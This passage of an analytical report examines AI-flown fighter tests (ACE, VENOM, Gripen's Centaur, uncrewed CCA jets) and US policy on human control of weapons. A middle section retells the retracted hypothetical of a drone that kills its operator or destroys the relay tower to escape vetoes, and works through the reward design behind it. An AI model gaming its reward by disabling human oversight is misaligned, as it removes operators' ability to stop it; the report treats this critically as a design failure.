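The number of fights also limits what the tests could show. If an agent's true win rate is 80%, about 20 decisive fights give an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that it wins more than half the time. If its true win rate is 60%, it takes nearly 200. Kendall's flight included about a dozen set-ups, so 200 would need around 16 flights like his. ACE had flown about eight of its 21 flights in December 2022, which left only about 13 for all its work in 2023. The September dogfights could therefore have shown that the AI was better if it won routinely, but they were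 probably too few to settle a close contest. If it was close, the officials who refused to say who won may not have known which side was better.

DARPA and the Air Force appear to have published none of these figures since. DARPA says the dogfights continued in 2024 but gives no results. In its July 2026 announcement about VENOM, DARPA cited the X-62A as proof that an agent could fly a fighter in a dogfight, but again gave no score. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and the DARPA programme manager, said in the same announcement that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

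### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a simulated combat AI describes a test that never took place. It comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a summit in London in May 2023. The organisers summarised the talk in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* reprints the original passage, which begins with "one simulated test" of a drone sent to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites.

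In PolitiFact's retelling of the story, a human made the final decision on each attack. The drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred outcome, so when the human said no, it attacked the human. Its trainers then taught it not to kill the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

Screenshots of the passage spread quickly online. On 2 June, the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation and said his remarks had been "taken out of context", according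 to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*.

According to TWZ, Hamilton added that the Air Force had not tested "any weaponized AI in this way (real or simulated)". The words "in this way" matter because ACE's agents had been flying with simulated weapons since the previous December.

The story is therefore not evidence that any AI has attacked its operator, even in a simulator. But a badly designed simulation could produce this behaviour. Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator forbids it to attack four of the ten sites. If it obeys, it gets 60 points. If there is no penalty for killing the operator, it can do that, attack every site and get 100. If the designers then subtract 50 points for killing the operator, that plan gets only 50, and obeying is better. But the drone loses no points for destroying the tower,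 so it can still get 100 by doing that and then attacking every site.

Killing the operator or destroying the tower helps the drone in the example only because it may fire when it receives no reply. If it needed a new "yes" for every site, either act would leave it with no points. The designers would also have to include the operator and the tower in the simulator as things the drone could destroy. A real test of this scenario would mostly have shown whether its designers had made these mistakes.

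Agents do exploit their simulators, as Falco did with its head-on gun attacks, so Hamilton had a point about reward. But he first told his story without naming a programme or giving a date or any data, which was good reason to doubt it even before he took it back.

### Chinese dogfights, simulated and real

The same Associated Press story said there was "no indication" that China had found a way to run tests outside a simulator. Taken literally, this was wrong, because more than a year earlier a Chinese journal had published a paper about a dogfight between two small drones, one with an AI aboard and the other flown by a person on the ground.

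According to the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, the human moved first, but the AI countered and got behind. The human dived to lure the AI into the ground, then tried rolling scissors, a maneuver in which the pilot suddenly slows and changes course to make the pursuer overshoot. Neither worked, and the team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds.

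The journal received *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) on 8 October 2022, two months before an AI agent first flew the X-62A. So the Chinese team had tested an AI against a human in real aircraft at least 11 months before ACE did.

The newspaper report is weak evidence of how good the AI was. It describes a single fight, and an evenly matched AI would win one fight half the time. The human flew by remote control, without feeling the aircraft move, and nothing in the report shows how skilled the pilot was. The AI could use data from ground sensors as well as its own, so, like the X-62A's early agents, it may not have had to find its opponent by itself.

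The researchers were fairly open about some limits, such as the small onboard computer and the need to train the AI on a large one on the ground. They were less careful when they suggested that the AI could fly almost any Chinese fighter because its decisions weren't tied to one aircraft's hardware. A small drone responds very differently from a heavy jet, so a test with two drones can't show that the AI would adapt to one.

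The American claim may have been right if it meant full-size fighters, since the Chinese test was close to the small-drone stage that DARPA had planned for ACE and then skipped. China now flies large uncrewed combat jets. Newdick (2026), in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV*, reports that Beijing is publicising a live-fire strike by the GJ-11 and its flights with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters. But neither dropping a bomb nor keeping formation is dogfighting, and an aircraft can do both without a trained agent.

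Most other Chinese claims rest on simulators. *Intelligent air combat decision making and simulation based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, pitted a simulated drone against a simulated jet. The South China Morning Post reported a claim that the system learned thousands of times faster than comparable American technology. Training speed depends a lot on how detailed the simulator is, so it is weak evidence of which side's agent would win.

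Janes relayed a Chinese military newspaper's account of an experienced pilot, Fang Guoyu, who at first beat an AI in a simulator and later couldn't. The account is believable given Banger's loss to an AI in 2020, although the Chinese AI, unlike Banger's opponent, was learning between fights. However, there is no score to check.

The Star's *China's red-eye AI just killed human pilots' last hope to win* (2025) probably has the biggest gap between its headline and the tests it describes. The researchers wrote a program that predicts an aircraft's next move from small movements of its rudder and other control surfaces, and tested it on simulated F-15 flights. The program might be useful to an air-defence gunner, but the tests described didn't pit it against human pilots.

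### Who gains from keeping the score secret?

The Chinese drone paper cites a version of Lockheed's AlphaDogfight paper and a DARPA announcement about the 2020 final. Rivals clearly read what American teams publish, which is a good reason to keep some results secret. For example, an enemy could learn what to try from a table of the starting positions from which an agent usually loses.

It is a weaker reason to withhold a win-loss total, because a score of, say, 14 wins and 11 losses reveals no tactics. Kendall also described the result of his own flight less than three weeks after the briefing at which officials refused to discuss their results.

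Hefron's other reason, that the score wasn't the point, is fair for a safety test, which can succeed even if the AI loses every fight. But Kendall said ACE's successes had contributed to his decision to go ahead with CCAs, on which the Air Force planned to spend billions of dollars. He made that decision in 2021, before an ACE agent had flown a fighter, so he can't have based it on the 2023 dogfights. Still, if the agents' performance is used to justify buying the aircraft, the people paying for them have reason to ask how well the agents did.

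Nearly everyone who knows how well the AI fights also benefits from making it look good. Kohler's announcement opens by saying that the Test Pilot School and DARPA were finalists for the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, and ends with a list of contractors, some of which hope to sell this kind of software. In its 2026 announcement, DARPA promises "war-deterring, war-winning capabilities". Deterrence creates an incentive to claim success without giving details, because it works best if a rival believes that the AI wins but can't test that belief.

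This means that good results are more likely to become public than bad ones, though it doesn't show that anyone lied. The public remarks fit that pattern. Officials and reporters have said that the agents won routinely, were beating pilots, performed well or came out about even. No official has described a day when the agents lost badly, although there must have been some.

Although the full results are secret, members of Congress and staff with security clearances can ask for them behind closed doors, and Congress decides on the funding. But a reviewer who sees only the programme's own summary could miss the fights that the testers excluded, and voters can't tell whether anybody asked about them. It would help a lot if a reviewer from outside the programme publicly confirmed having seen every fight and said, even without giving numbers, whether the agents won more than half of those that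 began from neutral. Neither the 2024 announcement of the dogfights nor DARPA's 2026 announcement mentions such a review.

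## Which AI-flown combat aircraft carry a pilot now, and which fly empty?

Outsiders can usually find out whether an AI-flown aircraft carried a pilot, even when they can't find out how well it fought. As of early December 2026, the AI-flown fighters with cockpits, the American VENOM F-16s and Sweden's Gripen E, carry a pilot who can take over. The American YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A have no cockpit and fly empty. The Air Force seems to have bought these uncrewed jets without first proving its software in the piloted ones. Both uncrewed designs had flown by the end of October 2025, and the Air Force ordered them into production a month before DARPA announced that an AI agent had flown a VENOM F-16.

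### One pilot and a switch

VENOM is a joint Air Force and DARPA project to turn six F-16s into AI test aircraft. A VENOM jet carries one person, while the X-62A normally carries two. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) describes a solo test pilot taking off from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Pilots began flying the modified jets in June 2026 to check that they still worked properly, and an AI agent took control in the air in July.

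It is unclear how many of the six have flown. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026), which summarises a newspaper report, says all six were flying by 22 July. Six days earlier, D'Urso's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) mentioned only the first. The project seems to have taken longer than the Air Force hoped. King, in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, wrote that a modified jet might be ready for testing within 18 months of the first F-16s reaching Eglin. The first flight came about 26 months after they arrived, though months of ground testing account for some of the difference.

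A kit connects the agent to the jet's flight controls and sensors, and the pilot flips a switch to hand over control or take it back. DARPA stresses that the kit leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. Altering the software the jet depends on to fly would normally require a lot of new safety testing. With the kit, engineers can replace the agent and leave the rest alone. They did have to change the hardware, adding an auto-throttle so the agent could control the engine as well as the control surfaces.

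The July announcement is good evidence that an agent can control a fairly ordinary F-16 without the X-62A's software to compensate for the jet's quirks. But DARPA hasn't said how many flights the agent made, what manoeuvres it flew or whether it had an opponent, so the announcement isn't evidence that the agent can fight in an F-16.

The fighting has so far taken place in simulators. Since 2024, the team has run one-on-one and then two-on-two battles, both within and beyond visual range. It can run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the agent's decisions vary, and tell the developers what to fix. No flight programme could do that, but even 1,000 runs can miss rare mistakes. A mistake that an agent makes on average once in every 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing.

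VENOM's F-16s are meant to always carry a pilot. When the first jets arrived, a squadron commander said in Air University's *F-16s arrive to be modified for autonomous testing* that the pilot would be able to start and stop particular algorithms, and that a VENOM jet would never simply "fly by itself". The Air Force could have flown the jets empty, as it already does with its QF-16s, old F-16s used as full-size target drones, but the test team wants a pilot aboard.

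DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) will next use VENOM's F-16s to test multiple agents in flight. AIR follows ACE and moves from dogfights to long-range combat with several aircraft on each side. The X-62A can't fly in a team of identical aircraft because only one exists, but six F-16s could in principle fly three against three. DARPA wants a human pilot to eventually command a team of uncrewed aircraft. AIR's new manager is Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who apparently also led the nine-pilot study of trust in live flight.

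### A fighter with one seat

Sweden put an AI agent straight into its newest fighter, Saab's Gripen E. The aircraft first flew with the agent, Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, on 28 May 2025. By the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur was flying long-range engagements against an older Gripen with a human pilot, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The testers varied the starting distance, speeds and angle of approach.

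In these engagements, which used simulated weapons, Centaur manoeuvred the jet and "cued the pilot to fire" (Saab, 2025). Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says that Centaur "issued fire commands", which could suggest that the pilot had no part in the shot. Saab's version is more likely to be right because Saab ran the flights, and Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* also describes the AI as cueing the pilot.

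The Gripen's own sensors tracked the target, ten months before an agent in the X-62A first steered using a sensor on its own jet. This was an important step towards realistic combat, though a radar aircraft also sent data to both Gripens. In some runs, the testers cut off the outside command-and-control data to test Centaur without it. They haven't published a score, so it is hard to say how well Centaur did.

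Helsing's vice president of AI, Antoine Bordes, estimated that Centaur had gained about 50 "pilot years" of experience in a few hours of simulation. This measures how much Centaur practiced, not its skill. The estimate equals 10,000 hours if he meant the roughly 200 hours a fighter pilot might fly in a year, or 438,000 hours if he meant continuous flight.

Nordic Defence Sector's *Saab och Helsing genomför testflygning med AI* and Defence Industry Europe both report that a safety pilot was aboard the AI-controlled Gripen E. Unlike the X-62A, the Gripen E has only one seat. The two-seat Gripen F first flew in 2026, according to Saab's *Gripen F completes its first flight*. The safety pilot was therefore the only person aboard, and had to take off, hand over control, watch both the agent and the sky, respond to the firing cues and be ready to take over.

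A single seat puts more work on one person and removes a backup. The X-62A's safety pilot can leave the test itself to an engineer. In a Gripen E or a VENOM F-16, people on the ground can help by radio, but nobody else aboard can take the controls if the pilot passes out or gets absorbed in a display.

Long-range combat gives a lone pilot more time to supervise an AI agent. Two jets that start 30 miles apart and close at 1,200 miles an hour take 90 seconds to meet. Jets in the X-62A's dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other, and from that distance they might have needed only about one second. A pilot who has a minute to react can reasonably supervise an agent alone, so Saab was probably wise to start with long-range combat. Saab says Centaur could later learn to dogfight, which would be much harder for one pilot to supervise.

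In November 2026, Saab announced that AI agents it had developed in-house had flown the Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab has trained the agents for a variety of air combat tasks. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that they trained for millions of flight hours in simulators, but doesn't mention who was aboard the Gripen. There was almost certainly a pilot, because the Gripen E is a crewed fighter and Saab has announced no uncrewed version.

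Saab says its agents could either help a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside. It doesn't have that uncrewed aircraft yet, so for now its agents can fly only with a pilot aboard or in a simulator. In August 2026, Saab showed a full-scale mock-up of one, the A3-001. *Saab showcases Swedish KFS future combat aircraft concept* (Jennings, 2026) describes it as one of at least six concepts.

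### Jets with no cockpit

General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. Anduril took longer partly because it wanted software, rather than a remote pilot, to fly the aircraft from the start (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). An Anduril executive said there was "no operator with a stick and throttle" behind the scenes.

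Anduril also said it had gone from a clean-sheet design to flight testing in 556 days, which puts the start in April 2024, when the Air Force picked the two companies. But the X-62A had already imitated an earlier design of the same jet, the Fury, in May 2023. Anduril can't have started entirely from scratch, though it may have redesigned the jet heavily after that.

An aircraft can fly without a pilot aboard and without a trained agent in control. QF-16 target drones fly empty, and the YFQ-44A mostly followed a plan on its first flights. An aircraft's capabilities depend on its mission software, which the Air Force now buys separately from the airframe, an approach it calls "software sold separately" (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). The same jet could therefore follow a simple plan one day and carry an air-combat agent the next.

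The Air Force ordered both designs into production in June 2026, when its secretary said the goal was more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Other reports give targets of at least 500 by 2032 and at least 1,000 eventually. These goals don't necessarily conflict, because they have different deadlines, but reaching 500 by 2032 would require the fleet to more than triple in the two or three years after 2029. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) puts the 2027 budget request at $996.5 million, plus $150 million for advance purchases. The larger sum would buy only about 35 jets at $28 million each, the price the Air Force hoped in 2024 to stay below.

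Both jets have now fired a missile, the YFQ-44A in July from under its wing and the YFQ-42A in November from an internal bay. They fired real missiles at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. The tests showed that a missile could leave the aircraft safely, which engineers have to establish first, but not whether it could hit a physical target.

In early December, two of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, a large military exercise. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) points out that neither type can refuel in the air, so the trip also gives outsiders an idea of the jets' range. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026) calls the exercise the jets' largest evaluation so far. The questions it should answer are still fairly basic. An officer from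 the unit preparing the jets for service said in September that it would show whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" worked. He also expected exercises like this to build trust. The Air Force has said it will release only limited details afterwards.

The best-known uncrewed jet of this kind from outside the United States and China is Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed first for Australia's air force. In 2026, it flew with a crewed F-15EX fighter during Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific. As with China's GJ-11, this is much easier than fighting beside a crewed aircraft. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that the exercise also tried out servicing the jet at a temporary forward base. The US Air Force unit responsible for trying out the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A was involved, though the MQ-28 isn't part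 of the American programme.

### Who was in the L-29s?

In flights over Iowa in 2024, Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa's laboratory put a "battle manager" in an L-39 trainer to command two L-29 jets flown by AI. The battle manager assigned targets using a touchscreen, and the L-29s worked together to defeat two mock enemies with simulated weapons. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) calls this a "crewed-uncrewed teaming mission", so a reader could easily conclude that the L-29s were empty.

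Aviation Today's *Skunk Works Partnership Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management With AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) reports that human pilots flew aboard both AI-controlled jets for safety, and that the mock enemies were L-29s as well. The L-29s stood in for drones, and every aircraft in this "crewed-uncrewed" mission probably had somebody aboard.

The AI sent its commands straight to the L-29s' autopilots, unlike in the Iowa laboratory's early ACE flights. Lockheed had run two earlier tests of this type, but this was the first with a person giving orders in real time.

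The battle manager's job was probably easier in this test than it would be in a single-seat fighter. The L-39 has two seats, and TWZ describes the battle manager as "riding in" it, so someone else was presumably flying. TWZ's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets* quotes Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had tried to manage a drone from a tablet in a jet. He found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while thinking about the other aircraft. The head of Lockheed's Skunk Works division thought a tablet might be the fastest way to start experimenting, but perhaps not the final answer.

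The arrangements compare as follows:

| Aircraft | People aboard | What the software does | Who can stop it | What has flown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM F-16 | One test pilot | Flies the jet once the pilot hands over | The pilot, with a switch | AI control since July 2026 |
| Gripen E | One pilot | Manoeuvres at long range and cues the pilot to fire | The pilot | Three flights with Centaur in 2025, Saab's own agents in 2026 |
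| L-29 (Iowa tests) | Human pilots for safety | Flies two jets as a team against assigned targets | The pilots aboard | Mock battles in 2024 |
| YFQ-42A, YFQ-44A | Nobody | Flies the jet and carries out a plan or an order | An operator elsewhere, by data link | Flights since 2025, a missile shot each in 2026 |

### What a pilot adds to a test

A pilot can bring the aircraft home when the agent fails. How much this is worth depends on how often the agent fails. Suppose a team plans 200 flights, and on each one there is a chance q that the agent does something that would destroy an empty jet. The team would expect to lose

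200 × q

aircraft. If q is 1%, that is two jets, or $56 million at $28 million each. If a pilot could rescue the aircraft 95% of the time, the expected loss would fall to 0.1 jets. So the team would be exchanging two wrecked drones for roughly a one-in-ten chance of crashing a jet with somebody in it. Many test teams would accept that, especially as a crash could also ground the programme for months.

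If the agent improves until q is one in 10,000, the team would expect to lose only 0.02 jets without a pilot. Having a pilot aboard would then save about half a million dollars over the programme, but the pilot would face the ordinary risks of 200 fighter flights. These numbers are made up, but they show why having a pilot aboard makes sense with an unproven agent and much less sense with a reliable one. A team that changes its agent every few days may be flying an unproven one for a long time.

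Access to airspace is probably another strong reason to carry a pilot. The Federal Aviation Administration restricts where and when uncrewed aircraft, even military ones, can fly in American airspace. A jet with a pilot aboard avoids many of these restrictions. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* (2025) reports that the Gripen E flights took place in Swedish civil airspace, and Saab boasts that it didn't need a military test range or an experimental aircraft. The Air Force would have needed various clearances for the uncrewed jets' trip to Florida. Trevithick and Altman think that crewed chase planes "surely" went along too, which would mean that the trip still required people in the air.

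This reason would disappear if regulators changed the rules, and it has nothing to do with how well an agent flies.

A pilot aboard also makes it easier to fly new software soon after engineers have written it, because the team can fly an agent that nobody has fully verified. In AVweb's *F-16s Begin Autonomous Flight Trials For U.S. Air Force VENOM Program*, an officer in the programme calls this "speed-to-ramp", meaning that developers should go as fast as they safely can. Jennings reports in *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* that Saab aims to turn software around in days and weeks rather than months and years. But much of the speed comes from keeping the agent separate from the software that keeps the jet flying, and the Air Force hopes for the same benefit on its uncrewed jets. With good monitors and a safe backup manoeuvre, engineers might be able to change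 the agents on those jets nearly as fast.

The last advantage is that an expert can watch the agent and tell developers whether its decisions are appropriate, as VENOM's pilots do. But according to AVweb, they do this during modelling, in simulation and after flights, and a pilot could do all of that from a desk with a good recording. Being in the cockpit lets the pilot feel the aircraft and see things its sensors may miss. This is useful in a dogfight, where an agent may fly too close or too roughly, but less so at long range, where the important decisions are about sensors and missiles and the pilot sees them on a screen anyway.

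### What the pilot costs the test

The most obvious risk of carrying a safety pilot is that the pilot could die. No public account reports a death or serious injury in an AI-flown fighter, but there have been few such flights, and practice air combat kills pilots even when no AI is involved. A safety pilot has to be aboard to do the job, so if a test isn't safe enough for a person, the team has to make it gentler or use an empty aircraft.

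VENOM's engineers have to make it gentler. Before the first flight, they planned tests to confirm that the agent's commands couldn't "break the aircraft or pilot", and to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what a pilot's body could stand. This limits what the agent can learn about a jet with nobody in it. In a level turn, the radius is

r = v² / (g√(n² − 1)),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and n is the g-force. At 500 miles an hour, a jet turns in a radius of about 1,870 feet at 9 g and about 1,400 feet at 12 g. A quarter off the radius would be a big advantage in a dogfight, and an agent that has practised only up to 9 g wouldn't know how to use it. But an empty jet can turn this hard only if its builders make it strong enough, which adds weight and cost. For a small, cheap jet that fights mostly at long range, they may decide not to bother. An empty jet could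 also push downwards harder, which pilots tolerate badly, so the limit on the crew may matter more there.

Endurance is a weaker objection to carrying a pilot. People get tired, particularly when an agent keeps maneuvering hard, and the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A have shown that they can fly 1,785 miles uncrewed. But the X-62A's early AI flights averaged about 85 minutes, and fighter pilots routinely fly for much longer. In most tests, the aircraft would probably run out of fuel before the pilot became too tired to continue. Endurance should matter much more in a war, when uncrewed jets might fly long patrols day after day.

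A piloted test fleet also adds expense, because the Air Force has to buy the kits, maintain six F-16s and supply trained test pilots, and still has to test the uncrewed jets afterward. DARPA's July announcement gives no cost for VENOM, so outsiders can't easily compare its cost with that of the drones a pilot might save. Converting F-16s that the Air Force already owned must have been cheaper than building new test aircraft.

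The most serious objection is that results from VENOM's crewed F-16s may not carry over to uncrewed jets. An F-16 differs from a YFQ-42A in size, shape and engine, and VENOM's aircraft can't imitate another aircraft as the X-62A can. The pilot also does some things that an uncrewed jet must do alone. Small Wars Journal says a human still commands the take-off in VENOM, whereas the YFQ-44A takes off by itself once ordered to. A VENOM flight also can't show how an agent would behave after losing its data link over the sea, because the pilot would still be there to fly the aircraft home.

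Other results should carry over well. If an agent can work out from real radar data which of four distant aircraft to deal with first, that ability depends little on whether it is flying an F-16. AIR will concentrate on this sort of problem, for which VENOM's real sensors and several identical jets are most useful. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* describes the X-62A as a "sandbox" that complements VENOM's more operational testing. It makes sense to test an agent's handling of a particular airframe on the X-62A, its teamwork and use of sensors on VENOM's jets, and take-offs, landings and lost links on the uncrewed jets.

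The order of events weakens the case for VENOM somewhat. An agent first flew one of its F-16s about 11 months after the YFQ-42A's first flight, and the production contracts came before the July announcement. VENOM therefore can't have done much to show whether the first uncrewed jets were worth buying. It can still improve the software the Air Force buys for them later, and the decision to buy software separately makes this more likely. ACE came early enough to influence the uncrewed jets, but it used the X-62A.

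### Crews in operational fighters

A front-line fighter may need a pilot even if the agent flies perfectly. VENOM aircraft carry a test pilot largely because the agent might fail, while the Gripen E would have a pilot with or without an AI. Adding an agent to the Gripen E therefore puts no additional person at risk. Saab hopes the agent will free the pilot to think about other things. The head of its Gripen business said the pilot "is still the commander of the aircraft, and will continue to be". TWZ suggests that an agent could help a small air force like Sweden's deal with a large Russian attack by working out which of many threats to handle first.

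The case for a crew depends heavily on communications. Uncrewed jets receive orders over networks, and an enemy will try to jam those networks. A pilot in the aircraft can still make decisions when communications fail. A pilot in a nearby fighter may also be able to reach uncrewed jets when a distant operator on the ground can't. This is one reason to keep some crewed fighters, but it doesn't show how many an air force needs or whether the pilot should also decide when to fire.

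The case against carrying a pilot is that pilots are expensive to protect and hard to replace. A crewed fighter needs a cockpit, an ejection seat and an oxygen supply, and its commander has to consider how to get the pilot back. An air force can send an empty jet on a mission that it would never order a pilot to fly. Colombia agreed in 2025 to pay €3.1 billion for 15 single-seat and two two-seat Gripens, according to Saab (2025). That is about €180 million per aircraft, far more than the $28 million ceiling for an uncrewed American jet. The comparison exaggerates the savings, because Colombia's price includes weapons, equipment and training, and the uncrewed jet is smaller and can do less. But an air force could still lose several uncrewed jets for the price of one crewed fighter.

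Pilots may also become less useful in the fight itself. Marcus Wandt, a test pilot and Saab's chief innovation officer, said after the 2025 flights that "it is not a given" that a pilot would beat an AI-supported opponent. He thought some pilots still had a chance, but that this would "change fast". Saab hasn't published the results needed to check this. It sells crewed fighters and the AI for them, so it gains if customers believe that a fighter needs both a pilot and AI. Wandt's view is still plausible, and it supports letting an agent do the manoeuvring whether or not a person is aboard.

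If an agent does the manoeuvring, the person's main job could be to command uncrewed jets. The United States plans to have crews do this from the F-22, the F-35 and the future F-47, with the uncrewed jets flying alongside. Atwood's trouble with the tablet suggests that a pilot may struggle to command them while also flying a fighter. An agent could take over the flying, as DARPA imagined when it began ACE. But the commander in Iowa probably had another person to fly the L-39, and the pilots in the Gripen trials had no drones to command. An air force that wants one person to command drones from a fighter flown by an agent will need to test the two together.

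## Does a person in the cockpit control the decision to fire?

A person in the cockpit controls the decision to fire only if the aircraft can't release a weapon without that person's approval. US policy requires neither this approval nor a person aboard. After landing from a flight in the X-62A in May 2024, Frank Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI, which was still learning, to decide whether to launch weapons in war. VOA's *US Air Force leader takes AI-controlled fighter jet ride* (2024) also reports his assurance that there would always be human oversight when weapons were used.

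Whether these statements are compatible depends on what Kendall meant by "oversight". The AI decides whether to launch if a person only watches and can call off an attack, but not if a person has to approve every shot. His reported remarks fit either meaning.

### Three decisions in one engagement

An attack in the air involves at least three decisions: how the aircraft manoeuvres, which target it selects and whether it fires. In this imaginary engagement, an AI agent flies a fighter with a pilot aboard, while a second pilot commands it from an F-22 some miles behind:

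1. The fighter's radar picks up two aircraft 40 miles away, and software classifies both as hostile.
2. The software selects the nearer one as the target because it will come into range first.
3. The agent climbs and turns to give the missile a better chance of hitting.
4. The F-22 pilot receives a request to fire, looks at the radar track and presses a button to approve.
5. The missile leaves the fighter.

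The pilot aboard the fighter made none of the three decisions. The F-22 pilot, in another aircraft, made only the last one. If the designers removed step 4, no person would make any of the decisions, and the pilot aboard the fighter might not notice.

Kendall's flight was a real example of this, though the weapons were simulated. The only thing he decided was when the AI would take over, because the test team had already determined the target by providing only one opponent.

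| Arrangement | Who manoeuvres | Who selects the target | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's flight | Agent | Test team, in advance | Agent (simulated) |
| Gripen E with Centaur | Agent | Test team, in advance | Pilot aboard, on the agent's cue (simulated) |
| Imaginary fighter | Agent | Software | Pilot of the F-22 |
| Imaginary fighter without step 4 | Agent | Software | Software |

The pilot in the imaginary fighter might still be able to stop the attack by taking back control before the launch, if the switch also cuts off the software's access to the weapons. But a veto protects people less well than a requirement for approval, which keeps the jet from firing when the pilot is distracted.

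A person can also press the button without having much say in the attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the lethal decision increasingly lies in the software that commands weapons, since it can combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when to strike. If a program on the ground finds an aircraft and marks it as hostile, a pilot who fires at it has decided to fire but has probably relied on the program to choose the target.

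### What a mock dogfight can show about firing

Kendall's flight was decent evidence that the agents could manoeuvre into position for a shot. It couldn't show whether they would shoot at the right aircraft, because the opponent was the only other aircraft in the fight, so even an agent that fired at everything it detected would have made no identification errors.

Identifying enemies is much harder in real airspace. Suppose software correctly classifies 99% of hostile aircraft and 99% of all others. In a region with 1,000 aircraft, 10 of them hostile, it would mark about 20 as enemies, and about 10 of those would be airliners or friendly jets. Despite the software's high accuracy, about half of the aircraft it marked would be misidentified, because so few aircraft are hostile.

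The decision to fire also requires judgements under the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. The law also protects people parachuting from an aircraft in distress. Kendall's flight did not test the agents on any of these judgements.

Kendall may have meant something narrower, such as trusting the AI to judge when a shot at a known enemy is likely to hit. The flight supports that reasonably well. But to support the broader claim, testers would need to mix airliners, friendly jets and decoys in with the enemies and count how often the agent fired at each.

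### What US policy requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide.

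The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to be aboard or to approve each shot. Its definitions, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), include weapons that a human only supervises (a human "on the loop"). Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told Breaking Defense that it didn't prohibit developing any particular weapon.

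The directive mostly controls such weapons through senior review. Three top officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the military fields it. A weapon that attacks only what an operator has selected doesn't need this review.

Some defensive weapons are also exempt from senior review. Software supervised by an operator may select and engage incoming equipment, such as missiles, to defend a crewed aircraft or ship against a sudden or overwhelming attack. Having a crew aboard can therefore make it easier to let software fire, presumably because the crew might die while someone decided whether to fire. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles on operations.

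The rules for ordinary attacks also leave the software more freedom than "human in the loop" may suggest. An operator can select a group of targets, and the Pentagon's examples include a "particular flight of enemy aircraft", according to Just Security. A pilot could therefore approve an attack on four enemy fighters and let the software choose which to shoot first and when.

The directive also requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. That could be difficult for trained agents, which ACE could change almost daily. Three busy senior Pentagon officials couldn't review every version, so the rule's practicality depends on how large a change must be to require a new review. The X-62A's dogfights probably didn't raise this problem, since the directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, but an armed CCA would.

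Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" of judgement is or who decides. The United States had defended this vagueness in 2016, telling the United Nations that the right level depends on the situation. This is partly fair, because a ship under missile attack and a jet looking for targets near an airport need different rules. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a given design breaks such a flexible standard.

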